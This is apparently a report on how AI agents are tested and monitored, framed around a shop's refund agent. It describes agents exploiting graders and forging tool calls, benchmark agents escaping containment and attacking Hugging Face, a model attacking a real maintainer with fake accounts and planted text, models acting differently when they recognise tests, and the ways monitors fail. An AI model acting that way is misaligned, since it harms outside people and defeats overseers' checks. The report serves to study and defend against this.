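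Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5 percent in the clean version to 31.3 percent with all the hazards present. The most damaging hazard was the request from the wrong person, which made agents fail 42.2 percent of the tasks they had otherwise passed. Allowing more tries did not make up for the hazards' effect. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93 percent of clean tasks on a single try, but only 44 percent of tasks with all the hazards even when the best of four tries counted.

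The strongest models fall furthest in percentage points, as Lia and Dipta stress, but a model that passes nearly everything can lose more points. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 96.6 to 56.0 percent, losing about 42 percent of its passes, while the average fell by 55 percent. Hazards are also far more frequent in the tests than in ordinary work, and most scenarios include a sentence telling the agent to read the messages that contain them. The results show which hazards agents handle badly, but not how often a shop would encounter them.

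Since 2024, old attacks have become a weak test of the best models, so evaluators have turned to new attacks, repeated attempts and ordinary mishaps. The results may not carry over to a real workplace. OpenAI cautions in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the grader is wrong

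Every rate above depends on a grader, and graders make mistakes of several kinds.

A program that checks the final state can miss a harm it was not written to detect. The grader for the damage form checks emails to outside addresses for the customer's record. If the agent pasted the record into a note on the refund, where the fraudster could read it, the grader would report that the attack had failed. Adding a check for notes would catch this leak, but the grader would still miss leaks through other places it doesn't check.

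Such a program can also raise a false alarm. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reuses scenarios from the Gray Swan contest with neutral text in place of the planted text. In a scenario about a fake delivery approval, the checker reported the harmful action for both models compared, even with the neutral text. Without the neutral version, a tester would have blamed the attack for something the agent does anyway. The clean version of the damage-form test serves the same purpose.

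Sometimes an agent passes a test by exploiting a gap between what the grader checks and what the tester meant. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records for such cases. In a test of whether models could exploit a specific software flaw, a model passed by crashing the target server instead in at least 4.8 percent of the logs. In two better-known benchmarks, the share was between 0.1 and 0.3 percent for each type of successful cheating they found. These figures are all lower bounds because they include only the cheating that the search found. They come from tests of ability, but a safety test can fail in the same way. If the refund grader accepts any approval on file, an agent with write access to that file could pass by approving its own refund.

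Some errors are bugs in the benchmarks. CAISI's staff had to fix several in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them, and Lia and Dipta mention an audit that found a benchmark counting empty responses as successes.

Model judges can assess meaning, which a fixed check cannot do, but their verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the Gray Swan contest, a judge scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the answer passed if every score was above 7. The organisers based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this contest's data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, reports that judges become less reliable as the input gets longer, which is a problem for grading trajectories that run to hundreds of steps. It also reports that a model in training learned to exploit a judge that inferred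 confidence from wording.

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. One classifier found that at least 20 percent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 percent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst summarised a malicious change to another company's code without making clear that it was malicious.

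Human judgments are an imperfect standard too, because people disagree with each other. To rate conversation quality, the Beam team has five people compare each pair of answers and keeps the three who agree most. Safety verdicts may well be easier to agree on, but a tester who reports how often a judge matches human opinion should also report how often the humans match each other.

Lia and Dipta give one of the better accuracy figures. Two model judges that read whole runs agreed with their grader's flags at least 95 percent of the time. The judges and the grader are all software, though, so they could make the same mistakes. Even at 95 percent accuracy, most flags can be false when violations are rare. Suppose the refund agent leaks data in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the grader gets 5 percent of all verdicts wrong. The grader will flag 9 or 10 of the real leaks and about 50 harmless runs, so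 the tester will report a rate of 6 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. A person can fix most of this by reading the 60 flagged runs. Missed leaks are harder to find because they are among the 940 unflagged runs, which nobody has a reason to read.

### The Hugging Face break-in and containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and obtained some private data.

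No person told the agents to do this. Many had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Most already had the correct answer by a forbidden route but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all of this for no gain in score.

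The evidence for this account is fairly good. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and saw the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The unreliable AI analysts did much of the reading, so the broad course of events is more certain than the individual percentages.

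A test of a capable agent therefore needs containment, meaning barriers that keep the agent's actions inside the test even if it tries to get out. The agents in July got around their barriers through a software installation service they all shared. Any service that a test environment shares with the outside world or with other runs is a possible way out. OpenAI has since moved to more isolated environments and tighter limits on internet access.

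Separating the runs also keeps their results independent. If a tester launches 1,000 agents that can leave each other notes, one agent's bad idea can spread to hundreds of others, and the tester no longer has 1,000 separate observations. The refund agent could have this problem on a small scale if its memory carried over from one test to the next, so each run starts from a fresh copy of the shop.

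Agents need a safe way to finish when a test task is impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's authors that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If both figures are right and cover the same set of tasks, models had already produced correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks by some other route, and a grader that checked only the answer would have passed them. OpenAI now trains models with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. In the refund test, a customer might ask for money back on an order that doesn't exist, and the agent should pass if it says so.

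Testers have to keep their records on a system that the agent can't write to, and a grader that reads a trajectory needs a copy from that system. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained tool calls that the agent had falsified. All the cases it found were small trials and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

Somebody also has to watch the test while it runs. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. Agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity only on July 19. The company says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes the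 computer scientist Daniel Alabi, who criticises the company for relying on an assessment made at the start. Alabi argues that whenever a long-running agent gains a new capability, testers should reassess the risk and whether the task should continue. OpenAI's new rules partly address this. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

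Containment matters most when testers remove protections on purpose. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Testing without safeguards still helps show what a model can do, but it puts the least restrained version of the agent in the test environment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it added stricter isolation, monitoring of complete trajectories, and an alignment check that a model must pass before the company uses it internally.

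The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI developers. A refund agent is much less likely to break into anything, but testing one can still affect people outside the test. If the tester connects the copy of the shop to the real email system, a successful attack sends a real message to whoever owns the address on the form.

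## Why the same agent behaves differently in different settings

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that the same model can be far less prone to attack infrastructure when it runs with ChatGPT's software and instructions than when it runs without them. Anyone who had tested the model in only one of these settings would have badly misjudged its behavior in the other. A certifier therefore needs to know what can differ between runs and how much each difference affects the agent's behavior.

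### What changes from run to run

A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so an agent can give different refunds in response to two identical emails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a serious case of this variation in July 2026, when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. A tester who ran the challenge on Mythos 5 only once would have had about a 79 percent chance of seeing no such action. Random sampling may not explain all of the variation, since the runs used the live internet, which also changes.

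Wording also affects how an agent behaves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a series of studies in which small changes in wording strongly changed a model's answers, even when the meaning stayed the same. Larger models and further training did not remove the effect. The shop can't do much about this because its customers choose their own words.

Scaffolds and tools change what an agent can do as well as what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a scaffold that Jiang and colleagues built for machine-learning competitions. With it, the share of OpenAI's o1-preview solutions that beat the median human rose from 13.6 to 59.1 percent. That model is now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer ones.

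Models are less reliable over many steps than in a single answer, partly because an error that stays in the record makes further errors more likely. Attackers can also exploit long conversations. Russinovich and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals in 56 percent of attempts by gradually escalating a conversation, though developers have long since replaced that model.

Memory can carry an error from one case to the next. If the refund agent's notes wrongly list a customer as a member of staff, the agent starts each of her later cases with that mistake. Messages from other agents can have a similar influence. The Hugging Face break-in is an example, but it was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how many of the agents would have attacked alone.

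The vendor can also replace the model behind the agent without telling the shop. Differences between announced versions suggest how much this could change the agent's behaviour, and they show that a newer version isn't always safer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

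### An experiment on the quality of the context

The shop controls one part of the context fairly well, namely the instructions, tool descriptions and reference material that it gives the agent. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, varied this part in steps while keeping the model the same. The study covered agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked in one of three conditions:

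- The poor context had a vague role, weak or missing tool guidance, little reference material and hardly any protection against planted instructions.
- The structured context added a clear role, precise tool descriptions and documents to rely on.
- The hardened context added rules on when to refuse, when to pass a case to a person and when to ask for confirmation, and it separated trusted instructions from untrusted text.

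In 300 conversations of 25 turns each, simulated users or material put the agents under pressure. AI jurors scored the agents' behaviour from 0 to 10 and counted critical failures. They also scored the context, but the behaviour scores did not include that score.

| Context | Context score | Overall behaviour | Safety | Tool use | Critical failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.46 | 4.11 |
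| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 | 4.95 | 6.25 | 1.33 |
| Hardened | 8.68 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 5.82 | 1.56 |

Better structure cut critical failures by about two thirds. Adding extra safety rules did not help further, and every behaviour score in the table fell slightly. Bousetouane suggests that the rules made agents more cautious and so less likely to finish borderline tasks. That could explain the lower score for tool use, but it would not easily explain the lower safety score and the rise in critical failures. The study reports no margins of error, so the small drop may be noise.

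The large improvement is more convincing, though the study has real weaknesses. Its only author works at the company whose tool did the grading, and AI jurors judged both the contexts and the behaviour. In a side study of written documents, the poor context scored 2 out of 10 for resisting hallucination (inventing facts), but a separate detector found no unsupported claims, so at least one of the two measures seems not to have measured what it was meant to.

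Bousetouane also reports that each quality of the context predicts a matching behaviour. The strongest correlation, 0.63, is between good reference material and fewer invented facts. But the structured context improved nearly all the qualities and behaviours at once, so almost any quality would correlate with almost any behaviour. Isolating the effect of the reference material would require adding it without changing the tool descriptions.

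The first row of the refund agent's certificate should therefore also cover the wording of its tool descriptions. If a shop rewrites them after certification, the agent's behaviour may change more than the shop realises.

### Why answers to questions may not predict actions

Running an agent through hundreds of long conversations is expensive. It is much cheaper to describe a situation to the bare model and ask what it would do, and many published safety tests work this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these questionnaires cannot support broad claims about agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

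1. A test supports a claim about safety only if it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is said to measure. A questionnaire on extraversion, for example, has to correlate with how outgoing people are in daily life.
2. A questionnaire records what a model answers to short descriptions. A claim about an agent's safety concerns what the model does inside a scaffold, across all the situations in which somebody might use it.
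3. The answers therefore support the claim only if behaviour carries over from the bare model to the agent, and from the situations tested to the others that matter.
4. There are good reasons to doubt that behaviour carries over to the agent, and little evidence that it does.
5. Carrying over between situations is also doubtful, because a few serious lapses in rare situations can make an otherwise well-behaved system unsafe.
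6. Until somebody demonstrates otherwise, questionnaire answers are not a sound basis for calling an agent safe.

Most of the paper defends the fourth step. It identifies four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent, which look like this for the $200 rule:

| Difference | In a questionnaire | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "A customer wants $340 back and no manager has approved it. Do you pay?" | A rambling email, two photos, an order record and a page of policy, none of which points out that approval is the issue |
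| Outputs | Yes or no | Any series of tool calls, including two refunds of $170 |
| Interaction | One answer | The manager is away, the customer writes again, and the payment system times out |
| Internal processing | An answer with no memory of earlier cases and often no planning | A plan that the scaffold asks for, plus notes from earlier cases |

The evidence for these differences is uneven. Sensitivity to wording is direct evidence about inputs. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, the answers can't both correctly predict what it would do. For outputs, the main figures measure ability. Schick and colleagues found that a model with tools correctly answered 27.3 percent of a set of time-related questions, against 3.9 percent for a similar model without them. For internal processing, a scaffold that made a model explore several lines of reasoning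 raised its success at a number puzzle from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent. These results show that a scaffold can greatly change what a model does, but not that it makes a model more willing to break rules.

Direct comparisons of behaviour are more relevant than questionnaires. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out when they run as agents, even if the attacker uses no special trick. Kumar and colleagues found the same for agents that operate a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training with human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young infer that safety training has the same weakness as questionnaires, because developers do most of it on short exchanges.

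The paper also questions why the answers would predict behaviour. They might if a model processed a description just as it would process the real situation, but this seems unlikely because models can often tell a test from real use. They might also if the model could predict its own behaviour, but it would need to know how it would act inside a scaffold it has never run in, and report this honestly. Models do have some self-knowledge. After training on their own answers, they predict those answers better than other models with the same training, and models trained to write insecure code can report that they do so. But predicting a long series of actions from a three-line description is much harder.

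Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard the central assumption as an open empirical question. They accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model used only in chat, and they would welcome one shown to work for agents.

Cheap tests such as questionnaires are probably best defended as a way to screen models, even if they don't predict each action. If models that give worse answers also tend to become worse agents, a shop could use a questionnaire to reject the worst candidates before paying for realistic tests. A questionnaire can also cover thousands of situations for the price of a few agent runs, and the results of those runs don't carry over reliably to other situations either. A tester could check whether worse answers go with worse behavior by giving 20 models both the questionnaire and a set of agent tasks and comparing the rankings. Even if the rankings matched, a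 certifier couldn't use them to state a maximum rate of unapproved refunds, because rankings don't show how often an agent makes such refunds.

### Replays of the Mythos 5 incident

AISI's follow-up to its July incident allows an unusually close comparison between a model's answers and its actions. In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created several fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted text.

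The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The conditions were also unusually permissive, since AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the challenge without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive approaches. Anthropic still called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

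Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. They did the following:

1. They took the record of the run up to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code.
2. They condensed it into a summary, as scaffolds commonly do when a record becomes too long for the model to take in.
3. They added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real.
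4. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the tool results, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. The attack rate fell only when the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, not in a summary of past work, so the model might have followed it more reliably there.

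Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, and in one respect goes further than their own evidence, because the model that answered the questions had the same detailed summary as the model that acted. A lack of information therefore can't explain the gap. But the researchers asked about harm and scope, not whether the model would attack, and a model can correctly judge an action harmful without predicting that it will hold back. The practical lesson for a certifier is still much the same. A refund agent's ability to explain the $200 rule perfectly is weak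 evidence that it follows the rule.

The replays also give a rare measurement of how accumulated memory can change an agent's behavior. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the 100 simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but both frequently continued one in the replays. The scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge, while the replays began with a summary of an attack already under way. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but this is a likely cause of the change. A refund agent that takes over a half-finished case, with a note that the $340 is about to go out, may therefore be less careful than one that starts from the customer's email.

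Järviniemi and colleagues found any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in between 11 and 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

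They call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning that favours whatever conclusion would let the model finish its task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but they couldn't check this without details of the training. Much of their evidence is also the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

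### When an agent recognises a test

An agent's suspicions during a test can distort the result in either direction. If it believes the people it deals with are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it believes somebody is checking its conduct, in which case the test understates the danger.

The 100 scenarios show how common both suspicions have become. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' full reasoning and recorded, among other things, why they stopped short of an attack and whether they stated that the tool results were fabricated, which in these simulations was true:

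| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given for stopping short | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
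| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where the attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was outside the task or harmful, which is more reassuring. The rate for GPT-6 Astra is the hardest to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had found, before the model's release, that it attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were outside its instructions, but since it usually recognised the fabrication, it might act differently on the real internet.

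Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether the model acts as intended) in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less. Better training could explain the drop in attacks, but so could better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which factor is responsible.

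Those comparisons are correlations between models. A stronger test would take a single model, change only its awareness of being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Hua and colleagues (2026), who did this by altering the internal states of models that recognise tests, so that they act as if they were deployed. A certifier could use the same method only with access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model from a vendor usually lacks.

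It is risky to excuse an agent's bad behaviour because it thought nobody real was involved, since both the agent and its testers can be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

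### The certifier's difficulty

A few tests of a car support a general claim because the car will behave in much the same way on other roads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast cars with agents, whose behaviour can change with details that nobody thought to test. A certifier who writes 500 test emails for the refund agent has covered a tiny part of what customers could send. Because one person thought of all 500, they are also not a random sample of the emails the agent will later receive.

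An agent might behave better in a test because a certifier chose the cases, whereas a car's braking doesn't improve when an inspector picks the road. For example, test emails can share signs that real ones lack, such as invented names, tidy grammar, or a suspicious number of orders just above $200. If the agent picks up on these signs, the choice of cases has changed the behaviour that the certifier wanted to measure.

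A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that the agent breaks the $200 rule at a rate *r* when it takes a case for real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of the test cases, the certifier will measure

measured rate = *r* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose the agent commits violations on 5 percent of the emails it takes for real (*r*) and on none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of the test emails (*s*), the measured violation rate is 0.5 percent. If it takes all the shop's real customers for real, the rate in use is 5 percent, ten times the certified rate. Testing with another 10,000 emails that have the same telltale signs would make the 0.5 percent estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

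The certifier could correct the result if *s* were known, but *s* is hard to measure. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45 percent of cases, but its reasoning had raised the idea unprompted in 2 percent. The model may have noticed more than it wrote down, or the question may have led it to consider the evaluation's purpose for the first time.

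### Partial remedies

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think evaluators cannot avoid placing agents in realistic situations that offer a genuine opportunity to misbehave. But AISI's challenge in July used the real internet, and a real maintainer came under attack as a result. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Its follow-up experiments used a simulator and harmed nobody, but GPT-6 Astra recognized the simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of their replay results.

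This conflict is milder for the refund agent, because its test copy of the shop pays out no money. The shop can make that copy more realistic by keeping the messy formatting and half-finished notes of its real order database. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest other ways to make a test realistic without making it dangerous, such as giving the agent goals that are unlikely to lead to serious harm. A tester can also check whether the model can recognize test emails by mixing them with real ones and asking it to sort them. If it sorts them no better than chance, it probably found no obvious difference, though a different prompt might still reveal one.

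The shop can also replay real cases. It takes last month's emails, removes personal details and runs the agent on them with copies of its tools. Customers wrote these emails, so they don't reflect the tester's habits, and they contain roughly the mix of requests that the agent receives.

A replay can use the recording only while the new agent does what the original agent did. If the original agent refunded a kettle at once and the new one asks for a photo, the recording has no customer reply to that request. Someone has to invent the reply, and from then on the case is partly a simulation. AISI's replays had this problem because the simulator had to make up every response after the edited summary. Last month's emails also contain few rare events and none of the attacks that criminals will invent later, so the certifier still has to write some cases.

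A third remedy is to check whether the assessment can detect the behaviour at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose assuming that it can't, then trying to disprove this with model organisms, models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. If the assessment detects their misbehaviour often enough across different scaffolds and situations, it has at least some construct validity. Models that misbehave without special training can serve the same purpose. For instance, a test for unsanctioned cyberattacks that detected no problem in Mythos 5 would have a serious flaw.

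To check its test, a certifier might train one version of the refund agent to skip approval whenever a customer mentions a medical emergency, and another to skip it whenever a manager is slow to answer. If the 500 test emails include no medical emergencies, the first version will pass, and the certifier will learn that the test misses that fault. Catching both versions would show that the test can detect those two faults, but an agent could have a third that nobody thought to test for.

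Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the method assumes models don't choose their responses to defeat the assessment. The certifier can partly examine this weakness by training another version that breaks the $200 rule only when it sees no sign of a test. If the test still catches it, the signs were too faint for that model to use. A more capable model might notice them.

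## How unsafe behaviour is detected while an agent runs

Tests before deployment must represent every email the refund agent will later receive. A detector checks the real emails and tool calls, so it doesn't depend on the agent behaving the same way in use as it did in testing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

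Developers can attach detectors at many points. Qi and colleagues list filters on what the agent reads, checks of its plan against the rules, permission gates on its actions, tests for unusual behaviour, and tamper-evident logs throughout. Most detectors follow one of four designs, which differ in what they read and how early they can act.

### A hijacked refund under four detectors

Suppose an email asks for a refund on a $340 coffee machine. The attached repair report contains a planted, false statement that a manager has already approved the payment. The agent looks up the order, treats the statement as the staff approval its policy requires, and calls the refund tool.

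The simplest detector is a pattern rule, a few lines of ordinary code that the scaffold runs on each proposed tool call. One rule might flag any refund above $200 if the log shows no approval from the staff tool. It needs only the amount and the log, adds almost no delay, and catches the $340 refund before any money moves. It would also flag the refund if the agent had just forgotten to ask for approval, so the shop still has to find out whether somebody attacked the agent. A rule also catches only what its author anticipated. The damage form that sent a customer's record to a fraudster would need a separate rule about email addresses, and no simple rule can determine whether a kettle caught fire. If the scaffold refuses the call instead of flagging it, the rule is an enforced limit.

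Developers can train a small model, called a classifier, on documents with and without planted instructions so that it gives each document a score between 0 and 1. In the refund case, the classifier reads the repair report before the agent does. If the score is high, the scaffold can hold the report back and prevent the hijack. A second classifier can check outgoing messages for personal data. These models are fast and need little computing power, but they usually have no access to the orders or the policy. If a customer forwards a genuine email in which Dana approves her refund, the text looks much like the fake report and may set off the same alarm.

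The third design uses a language model as a judge. The scaffold prompts it with the policy, the email, the attachment and the tool calls so far, and it assesses whether the next step complies. Its output can give the shop a reason for the alarm, such as that the only approval comes from an attachment. A judge can also compare an invented fire with what the customer wrote, which requires understanding both texts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of judges as common practice alongside traditional security and network monitoring, with judges reading the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A judge is slower and more expensive than a rule or a small classifier, because a large model has to read the record again, and it can misjudge a run just as a benchmark's grader can.

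The fourth design reads the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In its simplest form it computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at one point in the text, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To build a probe for hijacks, a developer records activations from runs in which the model followed a planted sentence and from runs in which it didn't. The probe can then score the $340 refund while the model is still writing the tool call.

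A probe needs little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. But its score comes with no explanation, and may reflect something that merely accompanied hijacks in the training data, such as long attachments. A shop that rents its model through an ordinary online service can't build a probe, because it doesn't receive the activations.

Other tools translate internal activity into text that people or other models can read. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the shop's vendor offers such a monitor, the shop should use it in addition to the rule on refunds above $200.

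### Building a detector for whole runs

A detector that reads trajectories needs examples of safe and unsafe ones. Ghosh and colleagues have published 10,796 recorded runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, some with defences switched on and some without. Each file holds the inputs, outputs and tool interactions of one complete run. Nearly all of the runs come from attacks, and only 400 are harmless. One false alarm among 400 runs is a rate of 0.25 percent, so 400 harmless runs are too few to distinguish a detector that raises one false alarm in 1,000 harmless runs from one that raises one in 10,000.

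Somebody also has to label each run by what the agent did, not whether it was attacked. If the agent read the fake repair report but still asked a manager, the correct label is "safe".

The developer next needs a taxonomy for sorting the failures. *AgentDoG* (2026), a detector from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. In the coffee machine example, these would be the attachment, the acceptance of an unverified approval, and a $340 loss. Such labels help whoever has to repair the fault, and they also reveal gaps in the training data. If the shop has 300 labelled hijacks but no case in which two agents misunderstood each other, it has little reason to expect the detector to recognise such a misunderstanding.

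The developer can then prompt a general model or train a smaller one. To prompt a model, the developer gives it the policy, the taxonomy and perhaps a few worked examples. The shop can start within a day and change the text whenever the policy changes, but it pays for a large model on every run. Training takes more data and effort up front. AgentDoG's models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are far smaller and cheaper to run than the leading general models.

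Most detectors produce a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unsafe runs and also flags more harmless ones. In principle, an alarm is worth reviewing when

*q* × *L* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability that the run is unsafe, *L* is the loss that a review would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs $5 of staff time. If it would save $340, it pays for itself when *q* is above about 1.5 percent. A leaked home address can cause much greater harm, so the threshold for outgoing emails should be lower than for refunds.

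Finally, the developer tests the detector on runs held back from training. If the same fake repair report appears in both the training and test runs with only the names changed, the detector can score well by recognising the report. The test is more informative if the developer holds back whole kinds of attack, some of the tools and at least one entire agent, and reports those results separately. A shop that buys a detector nearly always uses it in similarly unfamiliar conditions, since the developer has probably never seen the shop's refund tool.

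### Published results

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe a system from Meta in *LlamaFirewall*. It combines a small classifier for planted instructions with a language model that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. They tested both parts on AgentDojo:

| Detectors in use | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Classifier | 7.5% | 47.0% |
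| Language model judge | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The classifier stopped more than half of the successful attacks with almost no effect on ordinary work. The judge stopped more of them, but agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks. The larger of the classifier's two versions takes about 92 milliseconds to check a passage of text on a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one takes about 19.

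This test used agents that are now old and attacks from the benchmark that CAISI's new attacks easily outdid, so the 1.75 percent figure is a poor guide to how agents would fare against future attacks by fraudsters.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts checkable rules from policy documents and links them to the actions they govern. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and checks the action against them, partly by running code. In the refund example, it would retrieve the $200 rule and look for an approval. Its developers built a test set of about 3,000 instructions and trajectories from six web environments. The system caught 90.1 percent of violations, using 64.7 percent fewer model queries and 58.2 percent less time than earlier methods.

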